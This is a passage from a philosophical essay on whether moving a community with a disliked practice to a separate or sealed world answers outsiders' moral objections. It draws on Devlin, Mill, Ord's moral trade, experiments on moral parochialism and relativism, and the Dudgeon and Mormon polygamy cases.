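In *Making Men Moral* (1993), George argued that vice corrupts the people who practise it, sets a bad example to others and damages the moral environment in which everyone makes choices. A sealed world would set no example to outsiders and wouldn't damage their moral environment, but its inhabitants could corrupt themselves as easily there as anywhere else. A moralist who agreed with George would therefore have less reason to interfere with the sealed world than with the closed house, but would still have some.

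### The house Devlin wanted to protect

Devlin defended legal moralism on different grounds, in a lecture that Burra reprints. He argued that a group of people is a society because they share ideas, including ideas about how to live. If they stop agreeing about good and evil, they drift apart. A society may therefore use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law of treason to protect its government.

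Devlin compared a society to a house, with monogamy as part of the structure. Monogamy came into English life through Christianity, but he argued that a non-Christian who wants to live in the house has to accept it, because removing it would bring the house down. For the same reason, he denied that any area of private life was permanently beyond the law's reach. One man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt only himself, but Devlin asked what society would be like if half the population did the same.

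This suggests that separation could satisfy Devlin even though it couldn't satisfy a strict moralist. If the law exists to protect a society, there seems to be no reason for it to regulate people in a different one. This is an inference from Devlin's argument, which was about English criminal law, not distant communities.

Much of the lecture supports the inference. Devlin accepted that nine people out of ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still say it is not their business. He thought society could pass a collective judgment only on matters that affected it. He also observed that most societies tolerate some vices as long as those vices stay within bounds.

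According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Devlin's morality was relative to each society, so one could enforce monogamy and another polygamy. If the members of the closed house founded their own world, his argument would even allow them to punish someone who insisted on burying her mother.

Other passages make the limit less secure. Devlin said a society may protect itself against dangers from outside as well as inside. Suppose the townspeople heard of a world where people ate their dead and were happy, loyal and kind to one another. Some of the townspeople might begin to doubt that burial mattered, and their shared morality would weaken even though nobody had broken the law. A government that followed Devlin might treat the news as a threat. A seal that kept out the news would remove that threat, but distance alone would not.

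Devlin thought that shared ideas, not physical closeness, hold a society together, so the limit isn't strictly geographical either. Emigrants around another star who kept the town's laws and religion might still belong to its society. If a superintelligence governed thousands of worlds under one short list of common rules, it might even create a single society with a thin shared morality. Its members could then argue that eating the dead in any one world undermined the whole society.

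Devlin's passage on disgust poses the most difficulty for the inference. He said that if people calmly and dispassionately found a vice so abominable that "its mere presence is an offence", he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it. He was discussing the feelings of "the society in which we live", so he probably meant the vice's presence in that society. But people who feel this way about a practice are unlikely to object to it only in their own society.

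Devlin also noticed that people support monogamy because they think it good in itself, not because their society is organised around it. They believe their society adopted it because it is good. The citizens whose morality he wanted to protect would therefore often be strict moralists. His argument might give their government a reason to leave the distant world alone, but it would give the citizens no reason to think the meals there were acceptable. If the government told them that burial was right only where people believed in it, it might weaken the bonds that Devlin thought the law should preserve.

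The inference is sound for a sealed world whose inhabitants form their own society, if one accepts Devlin's claim about what holds societies together. Hart thought that Devlin had confused a society with its current morality, and that there was no evidence that every departure from that morality was dangerous. He added that the collapse of a society mainly devoted to persecuting a minority might be an improvement. Devlin replied that he had claimed only that immorality can threaten a society, as subversion can.

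Feinberg expected most later readers to conclude that the argument about disintegration could not be saved. Moralists who give it up for that reason must instead claim that the act itself is evil, and separation does nothing to address that claim.

### Objecting without force

A strict moralist may believe the distant meals are wrong and still think sending soldiers would be worse. She can try to persuade the people who eat them, refuse to deal with them, or offer them something in return for stopping.

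No one can persuade the people of a sealed world, because no one can communicate with them. Persuasion may also fail when people can communicate and have plenty of time. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, considers whether advice from superintelligent AI would lead people to agree about ethics, and concludes that widespread agreement is unlikely.

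Part of the reasoning is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People would also choose different AI advisers and different ways of reflecting. Many might find a moral truth too alien to act on, and if there isn't one, nothing obvious would draw them all to the same view. After a thousand years of letters, the town and the star could disagree more than when they started.

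The townswoman could instead refuse to buy from the members or sell to them. This would keep her from taking part in something she thought wrong, but it would put pressure on them only if they needed what she had. A community that a superintelligence had supplied with everything would hardly notice. Refusing to trade is also a peaceful protest only when the other side can live without the goods. If the town owned the power station that ran the members' simulated world, cutting off the electricity would kill them.

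### A diet in exchange for a donation

Bargaining would give the members a reason to stop even if they never changed their minds. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. Two children who swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's are making an ordinary trade. In moral trade, people exchange actions, and often each thinks the world is better as a result.

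Ord's main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor, but he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. Each is frustrated that the other won't make what looks like a small sacrifice. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

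Suppose Victoria earns $50,000 a year and used to give $100 of it to the poor. She now gives $500, and in return Paul has given up meat. Paul would never have done this for the animals' sake, but he thinks an extra $400 a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria would not have given the extra $400 for the sake of the poor alone, but Paul's change of diet roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents. Both have gained by their own standards, though neither has converted the other.

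People have made such trades. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes an arrangement with a vegan friend who missed cheese. Kaufman sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend can have some cheese.

The townswoman could try something similar. Suppose she owns the members' old land, which has a forest they think it would be wicked to cut down, and she cares little about trees. She might promise to preserve the forest if they buried their dead. The trade would work if they cared more about the forest than about the meal, and she cared more about burial than about the timber.

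The bargain would fail if the members felt as the Callatiae did. Ord accepts that some people have moral rules they won't break for any bargain. The members might agree to stop eating the dead for money if it is a treasured custom, but not if it is a duty they owe one another. The townswoman might also object if she thought that paying people not to desecrate the dead was itself degrading, though Ord suggests that she could still see some value in the result. He also points out that, according to Aristotle, people acquire virtues by acting as virtue requires, even if at first for the wrong reasons. After a few decades of practising burial, the members might come to care about it.

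Even if neither side would give way on the meal, they might still be able to trade. In another of Ord's examples, a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns. They realise that the gifts would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both admire. The town and the closed house could do the same with the money they spend fighting each other in court.

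Ord identifies two problems of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she could check from time to time. She also has to believe that he would have kept eating it without the agreement, which Paul himself may not know.

A sealed world makes the first problem much harder, because the townswoman could not visit to check whether the members were burying their dead. She would have to rely on a superintelligence with access to both sides. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts practically unbreakable and bargaining very easy, even among huge numbers of people. The number of people involved, which Calabresi and Melamed saw as an obstacle to private bargains, would then matter much less. The second problem would remain unless the AI could also predict what the members would have done without a deal.

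### Galaxies and hostages

Such bargains could be much larger between worlds, because more resources would be at stake. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority want as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

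This works because the two groups want different things and neither minds what the other does with its share. The townswoman does mind, but she could bargain with part of her galaxy. The members might care a great deal about keeping their rite and very little about spreading it, so they might promise never to take it beyond their own world in return for a few extra stars. She would still object to the meals that remained, but there would be far fewer than if the members had settled a million worlds.

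Forethought also discusses "hybrid goods", which satisfy two moral views with the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create a society whose members had both. For the closed house, a hybrid might be a meal of tissue grown from a few of the dead person's cells, followed by burial of the body. The townswoman could accept this if she objected to what happened to the corpse, but not if she thought that people should never treat human flesh as food.

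Caring about what happens in other people's worlds also makes a person easier to threaten. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Similarly, someone with no interest in eating the dead could threaten to found a thousand cannibal worlds unless the townswoman's people handed over their stars. If they agreed, they would lose the stars, and he could demand more. If they refused, he might carry out the threat to show that he meant it. Bold liberals would let him found his worlds, as long as everybody in them had consented.

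Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, threats carried out with only a small share of the future's resources could destroy most of its value. It isn't clear that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied the problem closely and that researchers publish little about it, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

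Objectors who outnumber the members might prefer to win a vote before the stars are divided up. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that majorities might ban the most valuable things because they don't appreciate them. It compares this with the drug laws of rich countries, which ban MDMA and psychedelics. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might consider these drugs the best things money can buy.

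The townswoman could reply that a ban is a loss only if the banned thing was good, and that eating the dead isn't. But she might be wrong, and if the ban covered every world, nobody could find out. *Convergence and Compromise* recommends giving at least a small share of resources to moral views that a small share would almost completely satisfy. The members of the closed house need only one world, so this recommendation would favour leaving them one.

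### Rewarding people for starting

If objectors pay people to give up a practice, they may encourage others to take it up. Ord gives the example of someone who thinks that animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. He can get the money without threatening anybody, just by looking like the sort of person they are paying.

This would be a minor problem if new practices were expensive to start. But suppose a superintelligence made it possible to found a sealed world for the price of a house, and outraged outsiders would pay ten times as much to persuade its inhabitants to bury their dead instead of eating them. People who had never wanted to eat the dead would then have a good financial reason to found such a world. The more strongly outsiders objected, the more they would offer, and the more of these worlds there would be.

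Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful on balance, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed the offers made things worse. That is plausible for a single large buyer, such as a government, which could see the effect of its own policy. It is less convincing for millions of separate objectors. Each would see the meals her own payment had stopped, but could easily overlook the encouragement it gave to imitators, because that effect would be spread thinly across many worlds.

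The objectors could agree to pay only communities that had practised the custom before anyone offered money, which would take away the reward for starting. But people who later came to the custom sincerely would get no offer, even if they were willing to give it up, and the townswoman would have to put up with their meals. The objectors would also be dealing with the communities that had kept the custom longest, and these might want the highest price or refuse any offer.

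## Whether distress and condemnation fade with distance

Suppose a superintelligence offers the townswoman a harmless pill. Unlike the drug that would have made her forget the closed house, the pill would only stop her being upset by it. She would still know that the members eat their dead, and they would go on doing so.

As with the drug, her complaint is about a feeling if she thinks the pill would put everything right, and about a wrong if she thinks it wouldn't. Her answer could also be mixed, since people often suffer from what they condemn. The moral residue is whatever she would still object to after taking the pill.

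The townswoman's comments about the pill are better evidence than whether she takes it. A widower with no complaint against anyone might refuse a pill that would end his grief because he thinks he ought to grieve. She might refuse hers for a similar reason, or because she distrusts anything that tampers with her feelings. She might also take it, sleep soundly, and still campaign against the meals.

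Distance could dull people's distress without changing their opinions, much as the pill does. It could also change their opinions, so that the same meal seemed less wrong if eaten around another star. Or people might feel and judge as before but lose the will to do anything about it. The table shows what people who held each position consistently would expect as the meal moved farther away.

| Position | Felt distress | Judged wrongness | Willingness to intervene |
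|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal in Mill's tradition | May fade, but gives no claim either way | May stay the same | Absent at every distance |
| Utilitarian who counts distress | Has to fade if distance is to help | Follows the total of happiness and suffering | Follows the same total, less the cost of acting |
| Strict moralist | May fade, as it does with ancient wrongs | Stays the same | Falls only as acting becomes harder or costlier |
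| Moralist of Devlin's kind | May fade | Stays the same for most citizens | Falls once the practice can't affect their society |

No experiment could refute these positions, because they concern what people ought to conclude, not what they do conclude. A strict moralist who learned that condemnation fades with distance could call the fading a bias, as many of us would if someone cared less about a murder because it happened abroad. But experiments can suggest how many outsiders would keep objecting to a distant world, and what their objection would consist of.

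### Thefts in a faraway country

Evolutionary theories of morality give a reason to expect condemnation to fade with distance. Condemning someone takes time and can start a fight. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) argued that it benefits a person mainly through her reputation among the people she deals with, who seldom gain anything from her opinion of a stranger overseas. They therefore expected people to condemn distant acts less, a pattern they called moral parochialism. By contrast, researchers who follow the psychologist Elliot Turiel expect adults to regard rules about harm, rights and justice as binding everywhere.

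Fessler and colleagues interviewed 237 adults in seven societies, including Tsimane' horticulturalists in South America, Ukrainian villagers and city dwellers in California. Interviewers read out seven short stories, including one in which a man steals a stranger's money, one in which a man beats his wife without provocation, and one in which a man rapes a woman he doesn't know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

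Participants in all seven societies rated an act less harshly when it was distant in space or time. The shift was especially strong among the Ukrainian villagers, smaller among the Californians, and much smaller in a Fijian community. Participants generally still thought the distant acts were bad.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, counted the same answers again and reached the opposite conclusion. They began with the acts that people had judged bad or extremely bad, and checked whether those judgments changed. The table gives their figures for acts in a faraway society.

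| Where participants lived | Number of participants | Still called the distant act bad | Did not soften at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane', Bolivia | 30 | 84% | 67% |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 32 | 92% | 75% |
| Karo Batak, Indonesia | 34 | 91% | 63% |
| Storozhnitsa, Ukraine | 30 | 88% | 57% |
| Sursurunga, Melanesia | 30 | 98% | 82% |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 49 | 83% | 73% |
| California, United States | 32 | 89% | 80% |

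In a simple average of the seven places, about 71% of judgments did not soften when the act happened far away. In another 18%, people judged the act less harshly but still thought it was bad, and in only 11% they no longer thought it was bad.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had only ever expected people to condemn distant wrongs a little less, not to excuse them. For faraway acts, the share of people who became milder was more than 11 times the share who became harsher, whereas random changes would have made the two shares about equal. Piazza and Sousa had reported a much more even split of 16 per cent against 10 per cent, but they averaged over all three suppositions and left out everyone who had stopped calling the act bad. Even allowing for those differences, the two counts are hard to reconcile.

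Fessler and colleagues also repeated their analysis with two categories, bad and not bad, as their critics preferred. The pattern held for the whole sample, though it disappeared in one of the seven societies. They suspected that their scale had hidden some of the softening because it had only two grades of badness.

Both sides can be right, because they were answering different questions. A theory about how moral judgment evolved needs only a consistent tendency, and the reply makes a good case that there is one. Someone planning separate worlds would also want to know how many people would still object, and the recount is more useful for that because it shows that about nine in ten of these judgments still went against the distant wrongdoer.

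A later experiment gives a better idea of the size of the shift. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022), Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues put six of the seven stories, leaving out the one about rape, to 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. They used a nine-point scale on which 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neither good nor bad. Two of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study, so this was not a fully independent test.

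| | Act in its original setting | Local leaders approve | Far away | Long ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.98 | 2.43 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| Seoul | 2.01 | 2.38 | 2.61 | 2.64 |

The shifts were consistent. After allowing for differences between participants, distance in space accounted for 18 per cent of the remaining variation in Los Angeles and 34 per cent in Seoul. But the average rating moved by only a quarter of a point in Los Angeles and six tenths of a point in Seoul, and stayed well on the bad side of the scale. In Los Angeles, the approval of local leaders softened the average rating more than distance did. The townswoman's reaction to the closed house might therefore depend as much on what her own mayor said about it as on where it stood.

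Every act in these stories had a victim, and liberals condemn theft and assault abroad as readily as moralists do. The results suggest that most people don't treat distance as an excuse for wronging somebody, but don't show how people would judge a meal eaten far away that everyone involved had agreed to.

### A dog for dinner, next year

Another group of experiments used acts much more like the meal. In one story, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. A family member has heard that dog meat is delicious and suggests cooking the dog for dinner. In another, a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and tell nobody. In the third, a woman cuts up an old national flag to use as cleaning rags.

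Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, expected distance to make people harsher because construal level theory holds that people picture nearby events in concrete detail and distant ones in abstract terms. On this theory, someone who imagines the siblings' act from a distance thinks of it only as incest and overlooks details such as the contraception. In experiments in Israel, participants did judge such acts more severely when they imagined them happening a year later rather than the next day, or from another person's point of view rather than their own.

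If this were reliable, it would be a reason to doubt that separation would calm people down. From a distance, the townswoman might think more about cannibalism and less about the members' consent and the careful preparation of the food.

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, repeated the experiment about time with 36 American students and reported the opposite result, that people judged acts in the near future more harshly. The averages printed in the article show harsher judgments of acts in the distant future, but this is probably a mistake, since a later analysis that included the same data also found that the American result was the opposite of the Israeli one.

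That analysis came from *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). Žeželj and Jokić registered their plans before collecting data, then asked 116 students in Belgrade to imagine the acts happening either the next day or the next year. The two groups' judgments differed by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, where 0.2 usually counts as small. When they added the Israeli and American data, for a total of 210 people, the difference was 0.07. The margin of error still allowed for a modest effect in either direction.

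The Belgrade students severely condemned two of the harmless acts at both dates. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), they rated eating the dog −3.8 on average and the incest −3.9. They saw little wrong with dusting with the flag. Time came close to having an effect only in the dog story, where the students judged the more distant meal less harshly, at −3.4 rather than −4.2.

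Žeželj and Jokić did confirm the effect of taking another person's perspective. Among 105 students, those who judged from the perspective of someone they knew were harsher than those who judged for themselves, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The result is weak evidence about separate worlds, because the study varied who was judging and not how far away the act was, and the townswoman would judge a distant meal from her own perspective.

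The results on abstract thinking were odder. Gong and Medin prompted some students to think abstractly by repeatedly asking them *why* they should stay healthy, and others to think concretely by asking *how*. The concrete group then judged the taboo acts more harshly, and the same happened in Belgrade. Across three laboratories and 163 people, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation. Gong and Medin suggested that concrete thinking makes people picture the act more vividly, which may provoke a stronger reaction.

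Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, also pointed out that none of the studies of time they discussed had checked whether imagining next year made people think more abstractly. In the same exchange, Eyal and colleagues accepted that the effects of time were inconsistent, but suggested another explanation for the why-and-how result, which is that asking why something happened may lead people to look for excuses. In a new experiment with 83 students, those who considered why the characters had acted as they did thought more about the circumstances and less about the broken rule.

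On either explanation, how people learn about a practice could matter more than how far away it is. Watching a whole meal around another star on camera might upset the townswoman more than hearing a vague rumour of one in the next street. Learning why the members eat their dead, and what the rite means to them, might soften her view of either. However, none of these experiments set the breaking of a harmless taboo in another country, so they do not show how physical distance would affect her judgment.

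### Judges from the Amazon and from outer space

People in separate worlds would differ in values as well as location. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when the person who approves of an act has a very different way of life. The researchers asked participants whether two people who disagreed about the act could both be right, not whether the act was wrong.

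In their first experiment, 223 students in New York read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan, who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. A classmate thinks each act is wrong, and somebody else thinks it is permissible. For some participants, that person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a member of the Mamilons, an invented Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or one of the Pentars, extraterrestrials who care nothing for love or friendship and want the universe to contain as many equilateral pentagons as possible.

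The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 when the classmate disagreed with Sam, 4.4 with the Mamilon and 3.2 with the Pentar. A sample of 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern more weakly. In another experiment, 61 students considered all three judges one after another and still gave different answers (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), so they apparently didn't think it was a mistake to answer differently for each judge.

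People did not think that both sides could be right in every disagreement with a stranger. When a Mamilon believed Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, students at Duke University tended to say that somebody had to be wrong. They were much less inclined to say so when the disagreement was about robbing a charity.

Sarkissian and colleagues also varied where the wrongdoer lived, which is more relevant to separation. For half of the 118 students, the child-killer was American and the stabber went to their own college. For the rest, both men were Algerian. Overall, this made no difference to whether the students thought both judges could be right. They insisted most strongly that at least one judge was wrong when the wrongdoer and both judges were local. Otherwise, their answers depended on the judge's culture rather than the wrongdoer's.

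If the finding is sound, sending the closed house to another star wouldn't by itself make outsiders think its members might be right about the meal. But if the members' descendants came to think and feel very differently from people on Earth, outsiders might become more willing to say that neither side was mistaken. This willingness seems to develop with age. *Children's developing metaethical judgments* describes an experiment with 136 children aged four, six and nine, in which only the nine-year-olds were more willing to say both sides could be right when one was an extraterrestrial.

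Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, doubted that participants were really relativists. Someone who hears that a Mamilon approves of the stabbing may assume that the Mamilon has mistaken it for something else, perhaps a ritual the victim had agreed to. The Mamilon and the classmate would then be judging different acts, and both could be right without morality being relative.

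Sousa and colleagues replicated the original pattern with 615 American adults, but follow-up questions supported their suspicion. When they changed the stories to rule out such misunderstandings, most participants said only one side could be right, even when the other was an alien. The earlier results therefore show less tolerance of different moralities than they seemed to.

The correction has mixed implications for the closed house. The diners know exactly what they are eating, so the townswoman can't explain their approval as a misunderstanding. But participants in these later experiments were most confident that there was one right answer when they thought an act was unjust, and it is hard to say whom the diners treat unjustly. The closed house also involves actual consent, which participants may have only imagined in the stabbing case.

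People may also think that some moral questions have objective answers and others don't. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of several dozen studies, reports that participants in an influential early study mostly treated robbery as objectively wrong but treated many other moral matters as having no objective answer. Moss and colleagues (2025) describe the same mixture in more recent work, and add that people disagree about which issues have objective answers. Two neighbours who both hate the idea of the meal might therefore react differently once it moved away, because only one of them thinks of burial as a local custom.

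### Distress and the will to act

Nearly all these experiments measured judgments, but a utilitarian needs to know how much people suffer. Holbrook and colleagues did not measure feelings, and they warn that someone may rate an act as less wrong yet find it just as upsetting. Gong and Medin did not measure feelings in their published experiments either, though they mention preliminary work in Israel in which abstract and concrete thinkers felt about equally disgusted.

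The earlier utilitarian example assumed that moving a custom far away would cut each outsider's distress by 90 per cent, enough for the practitioners' gain of 5 million units to exceed the outsiders' loss. In the ratings, condemnation fell much less, by about 8 per cent in Los Angeles and 20 per cent in Seoul, measured from the neutral point of the scale.

If distress fell in the same proportions, the outsiders' loss would shrink only from 10 million units to 9.2 million or 8 million, and would still exceed the gain. These totals are not estimates, because ratings of theft are a poor guide to how much sleep people would lose over a meal. But a utilitarian who relies on distance to protect unpopular customs assumes a large fall in distress that none of these experiments demonstrated.

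Willingness to intervene may not change with distance in the same way as distress or condemnation. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. The closeness of their relationship to the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they said was acceptable.

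If the same holds for strangers' customs, the townswoman might still condemn the distant meal long after she stopped wanting anyone to prevent it. That would suit a liberal, who objects to force but not to disapproval. But closeness in that experiment meant personal ties rather than physical distance, and the brother who can't bear what the members will do to his sister's body would still be her brother if she moved to another star.

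Fessler and colleagues expect distance to have a larger effect when people must give something up to act on their judgments, such as their own money to penalise wrongdoers abroad. They had not tested this. Their interviewees condemned a faraway thief by pointing to a mark on a printed line, which took little effort and no money.

Distance might also change which features of an act people notice without changing how harshly they judge it on average. In an experiment described in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants judged a character from near or far. The two groups were about equally harsh overall, but the far group distinguished more sharply between a character who had a broader harmful goal in mind and one who did not. The far group's responsibility ratings for the two differed by 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 points in the near group.

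*Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* describes similar results for a killing set two weeks or 75 years in the past, and for an event set in Canada or Russia. When the event was distant, people gave more weight to the killer's purpose and less to whether the killer controlled the physical act. If this carried over to the closed house, distance would make people judge the members less harshly, because they eat the dead deliberately but mean no harm.

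### From another country to another star

The furthest places in these experiments, apart from the home of the Pentars, were other countries on Earth. Someone in Seoul who hears about a theft in a distant society can still imagine meeting the thief, buying his goods or seeing his methods spread. None of this could happen if the thief lived in a sealed world, so people might condemn the theft much less than one overseas. The complete separation might also make no further difference, if people already treat everything beyond their own surroundings as far away.

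The evolutionary explanation doesn't settle which is more likely. On that account, the townswoman gains or loses by what her neighbours think of her when she condemns someone, and they stay next door wherever the members go. Fessler and colleagues made an exception for conflicts between rival groups, in which condemning outsiders can raise a person's standing at home. If the town came to treat hatred of the cannibal world as a sign of loyalty, she could gain as much by denouncing it from four light years away as she could if the members lived four streets away, and she wouldn't have to fear their reply.

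Participants also spent only a few minutes thinking about imaginary people, whereas outsiders would know about a real cannibal world for the rest of their lives. Some might get used to it within a month, while others might think of it at every funeral. A single rating taken right after a story can't distinguish between these two groups, although a utilitarian adding up their distress over a lifetime would get very different totals.

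## What happened when disliked practices were private or far away

Outsiders have sometimes known for years about practices that they hated but never saw. In four legal disputes, people objected to conduct that took place in private or far away. Men in Belfast had sex with other men at home, Mormons in the Utah desert married several wives, hunters killed seals on the ice off Canada, and farmers in states such as Iowa kept sows in narrow crates. Most of the objectors had little or no contact with the conduct, so the disputes are some evidence of what people still complain about without such contact.

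### A search in Belfast

In January 1976 police searched the Belfast home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk, for drugs. They found letters and diaries about his sex life with men, and questioned him about it for four and a half hours. A year later prosecutors decided not to charge him, and he got his papers back covered in annotations. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), a man in Northern Ireland could still go to prison, in theory for life, for sex with another consenting adult man in private. England and Wales had legalised such acts for men over 21 in 1967, and Scotland had followed in 1980.

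In 1978 the British government proposed the same change for Northern Ireland and asked for comments. Most replies were hostile, and a petition to "Save Ulster from Sodomy" collected nearly 70,000 signatures. The government dropped the proposal the next year. But an opinion poll had found people evenly divided about bringing the law on divorce and homosexuality into line with England's, and an independent commission had reported that few people would strongly oppose a change. Anyone estimating the public's distress from letters and petitions would have heard mainly from the most upset people.

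The churches that opposed changing the law mostly predicted bad consequences. The Roman Catholic bishops expected moral standards to decline and young people to come under pressure. The Presbyterian Church thought the public might take the change as permission, or even approval. Devlin had feared much the same for England.

The court accepted that many people sincerely believed the change would damage the moral fabric of their society, and that communities within one state may have different moral needs. But prosecutors had left consenting men over 21 alone for years, and nobody had shown that morals had suffered or that the public wanted stricter enforcement. Those years were a rough test of Devlin's claim that immorality can threaten a society. Judge Matscher, who dissented, called the argument purely speculative. His objection has some force because the court had no measure of moral standards.

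The court ruled that bare-knowledge offence can't justify punishment on its own when only consenting adults are involved, even though people who think homosexuality immoral "may be shocked, offended or disturbed" by what others do in private. Feinberg reached a similar conclusion a few years later. The court's method was also closer to Feinberg's balancing than to Mill's refusal to count such offence at all. It treated the moral attitudes of Northern Ireland as relevant, but found the reasons for keeping the law too weak to justify its effects on Dudgeon's life.

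Dudgeon won by fifteen votes to four. Three of the dissenters thought he wasn't a victim, because nobody had prosecuted him. The fourth, Judge Zekia of Cyprus, argued that a religious majority was also entitled to respect for its moral beliefs, and predicted an outcry if the law changed. Cyprus had a similar law, which he thought might bias him or help him forecast the reaction. Northern Ireland legalised private homosexual acts between consenting men in 1982, according to the Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom*.

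Privacy had given Dudgeon only partial protection. Prosecutors hardly ever used the criminal law against men like him, but it gave the police a reason to read his diaries. He and the people who disapproved of him lived under the same law, and each side wanted it to reflect its own view. The judgment settled what the state could do to him, but it didn't require his neighbours to think better of him. The court said that making an act legal does not imply approving of it.

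### A settlement in the desert

The Mormons still faced hostility after they moved far from their critics. A mob killed their founder, Joseph Smith, in 1844, and their neighbours then drove them out of Illinois. In 1847 they began to settle around the Great Salt Lake, more than a thousand miles to the west. Mill complained in *On Liberty* that many people in Britain said openly that it would be right, though inconvenient, to send an expedition against them.

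Mill objected strongly to Mormon polygamy because he thought it violated the principle of liberty itself, by binding women while freeing men from any equal obligation. He still defended leaving the Mormons alone. He argued that the women had entered these marriages as freely as women entered any others, since custom everywhere taught women that they had to marry, and many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. The Mormons had also left the places that could not tolerate them, and did not ask other countries to recognise their marriages.

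Mill thought outsiders should leave the Mormons alone only if the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations and let anyone who was dissatisfied leave, and if the people who suffered under polygamy didn't ask for outside help. In that case, he didn't think being "a scandal to persons some thousands of miles distant" was a reason to end the practice. He told critics who feared that polygamy would spread that a civilisation too feeble to argue against a custom it had already defeated deserved to fall.

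Mill was wrong about Utah in two ways that matter for any plan to settle groups on empty land. He wrote that the Mormons were the first to make it habitable, but Utes, Shoshones and other peoples were already living there. He also wrote as if the Mormons had a country of their own. But the United States had taken the region from Mexico in 1848 and organised it as a territory in 1850, so Congress could legislate for it directly.

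In 1862 Congress banned polygamy in the territories and limited how much property a church could own there. *Davis v. Beason* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1890) quotes a later text of the ban, which set penalties of up to five years in prison and a $500 fine. For years officials hardly enforced the ban. The country was fighting a civil war, Utah was weeks away by wagon, and Mormon juries were unlikely to convict. Distance seems to have protected the Mormons by making it harder to act against them, without making anyone in Washington approve of polygamy. The transcontinental railway reached Utah in 1869, and the serious prosecutions came after that.

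George Reynolds, a prominent Mormon, allowed his second marriage to become a test case. He argued that his religion had made it his duty to marry again. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction for bigamy in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879). Chief Justice Morrison Waite argued that the law could restrict actions but not beliefs. The government could stop a man from killing someone even if his religion required human sacrifice, Waite reasoned, and it could likewise stop Reynolds from taking a second wife.

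Waite called polygamy "odious" to the peoples of northern and western Europe, but he also gave other reasons for banning it. He thought that society was built on marriage, and cited the jurist Francis Lieber's view that polygamy leads to patriarchal rule and, in large communities, to despotism. Devlin similarly compared society to a house with monogamy in its structure. Waite's argument gave Congress a reason to act in Utah only if Utah was part of the same society. Waite plainly thought it was, because the United States had exclusive control of the territories.

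Congress went much further in the 1880s, making it a crime to cohabit with more than one woman, which was easier to prove than a secret wedding, and barring polygamists from voting. In 1887 it dissolved the church as a legal corporation and provided for the government to seize much of its property. In the *Davis* case, the Supreme Court let Idaho Territory deny the vote to anyone who belonged to an organisation that taught polygamy, whether or not they practised it.

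In September 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a statement known as the Manifesto, which advised Mormons not to enter any marriage the law forbade. Utah became a state in 1896, after several earlier attempts, with a constitution that prohibited polygamy. One could call this a bargain, since the Mormons wanted statehood and Congress could withhold it, but it wasn't the friendly kind that Ord describes, because Congress already had the church's property.

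Supporters of the campaign often said they wanted to rescue women. The judge at Reynolds's trial told the jury to think of polygamy's innocent victims, and the Supreme Court found nothing wrong with that. But many Mormon women publicly defended polygamy, and Congress did not trust them to say what they wanted. The same 1887 law took the vote away from all women in Utah, who had held it since 1870.

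### The trade in seal products

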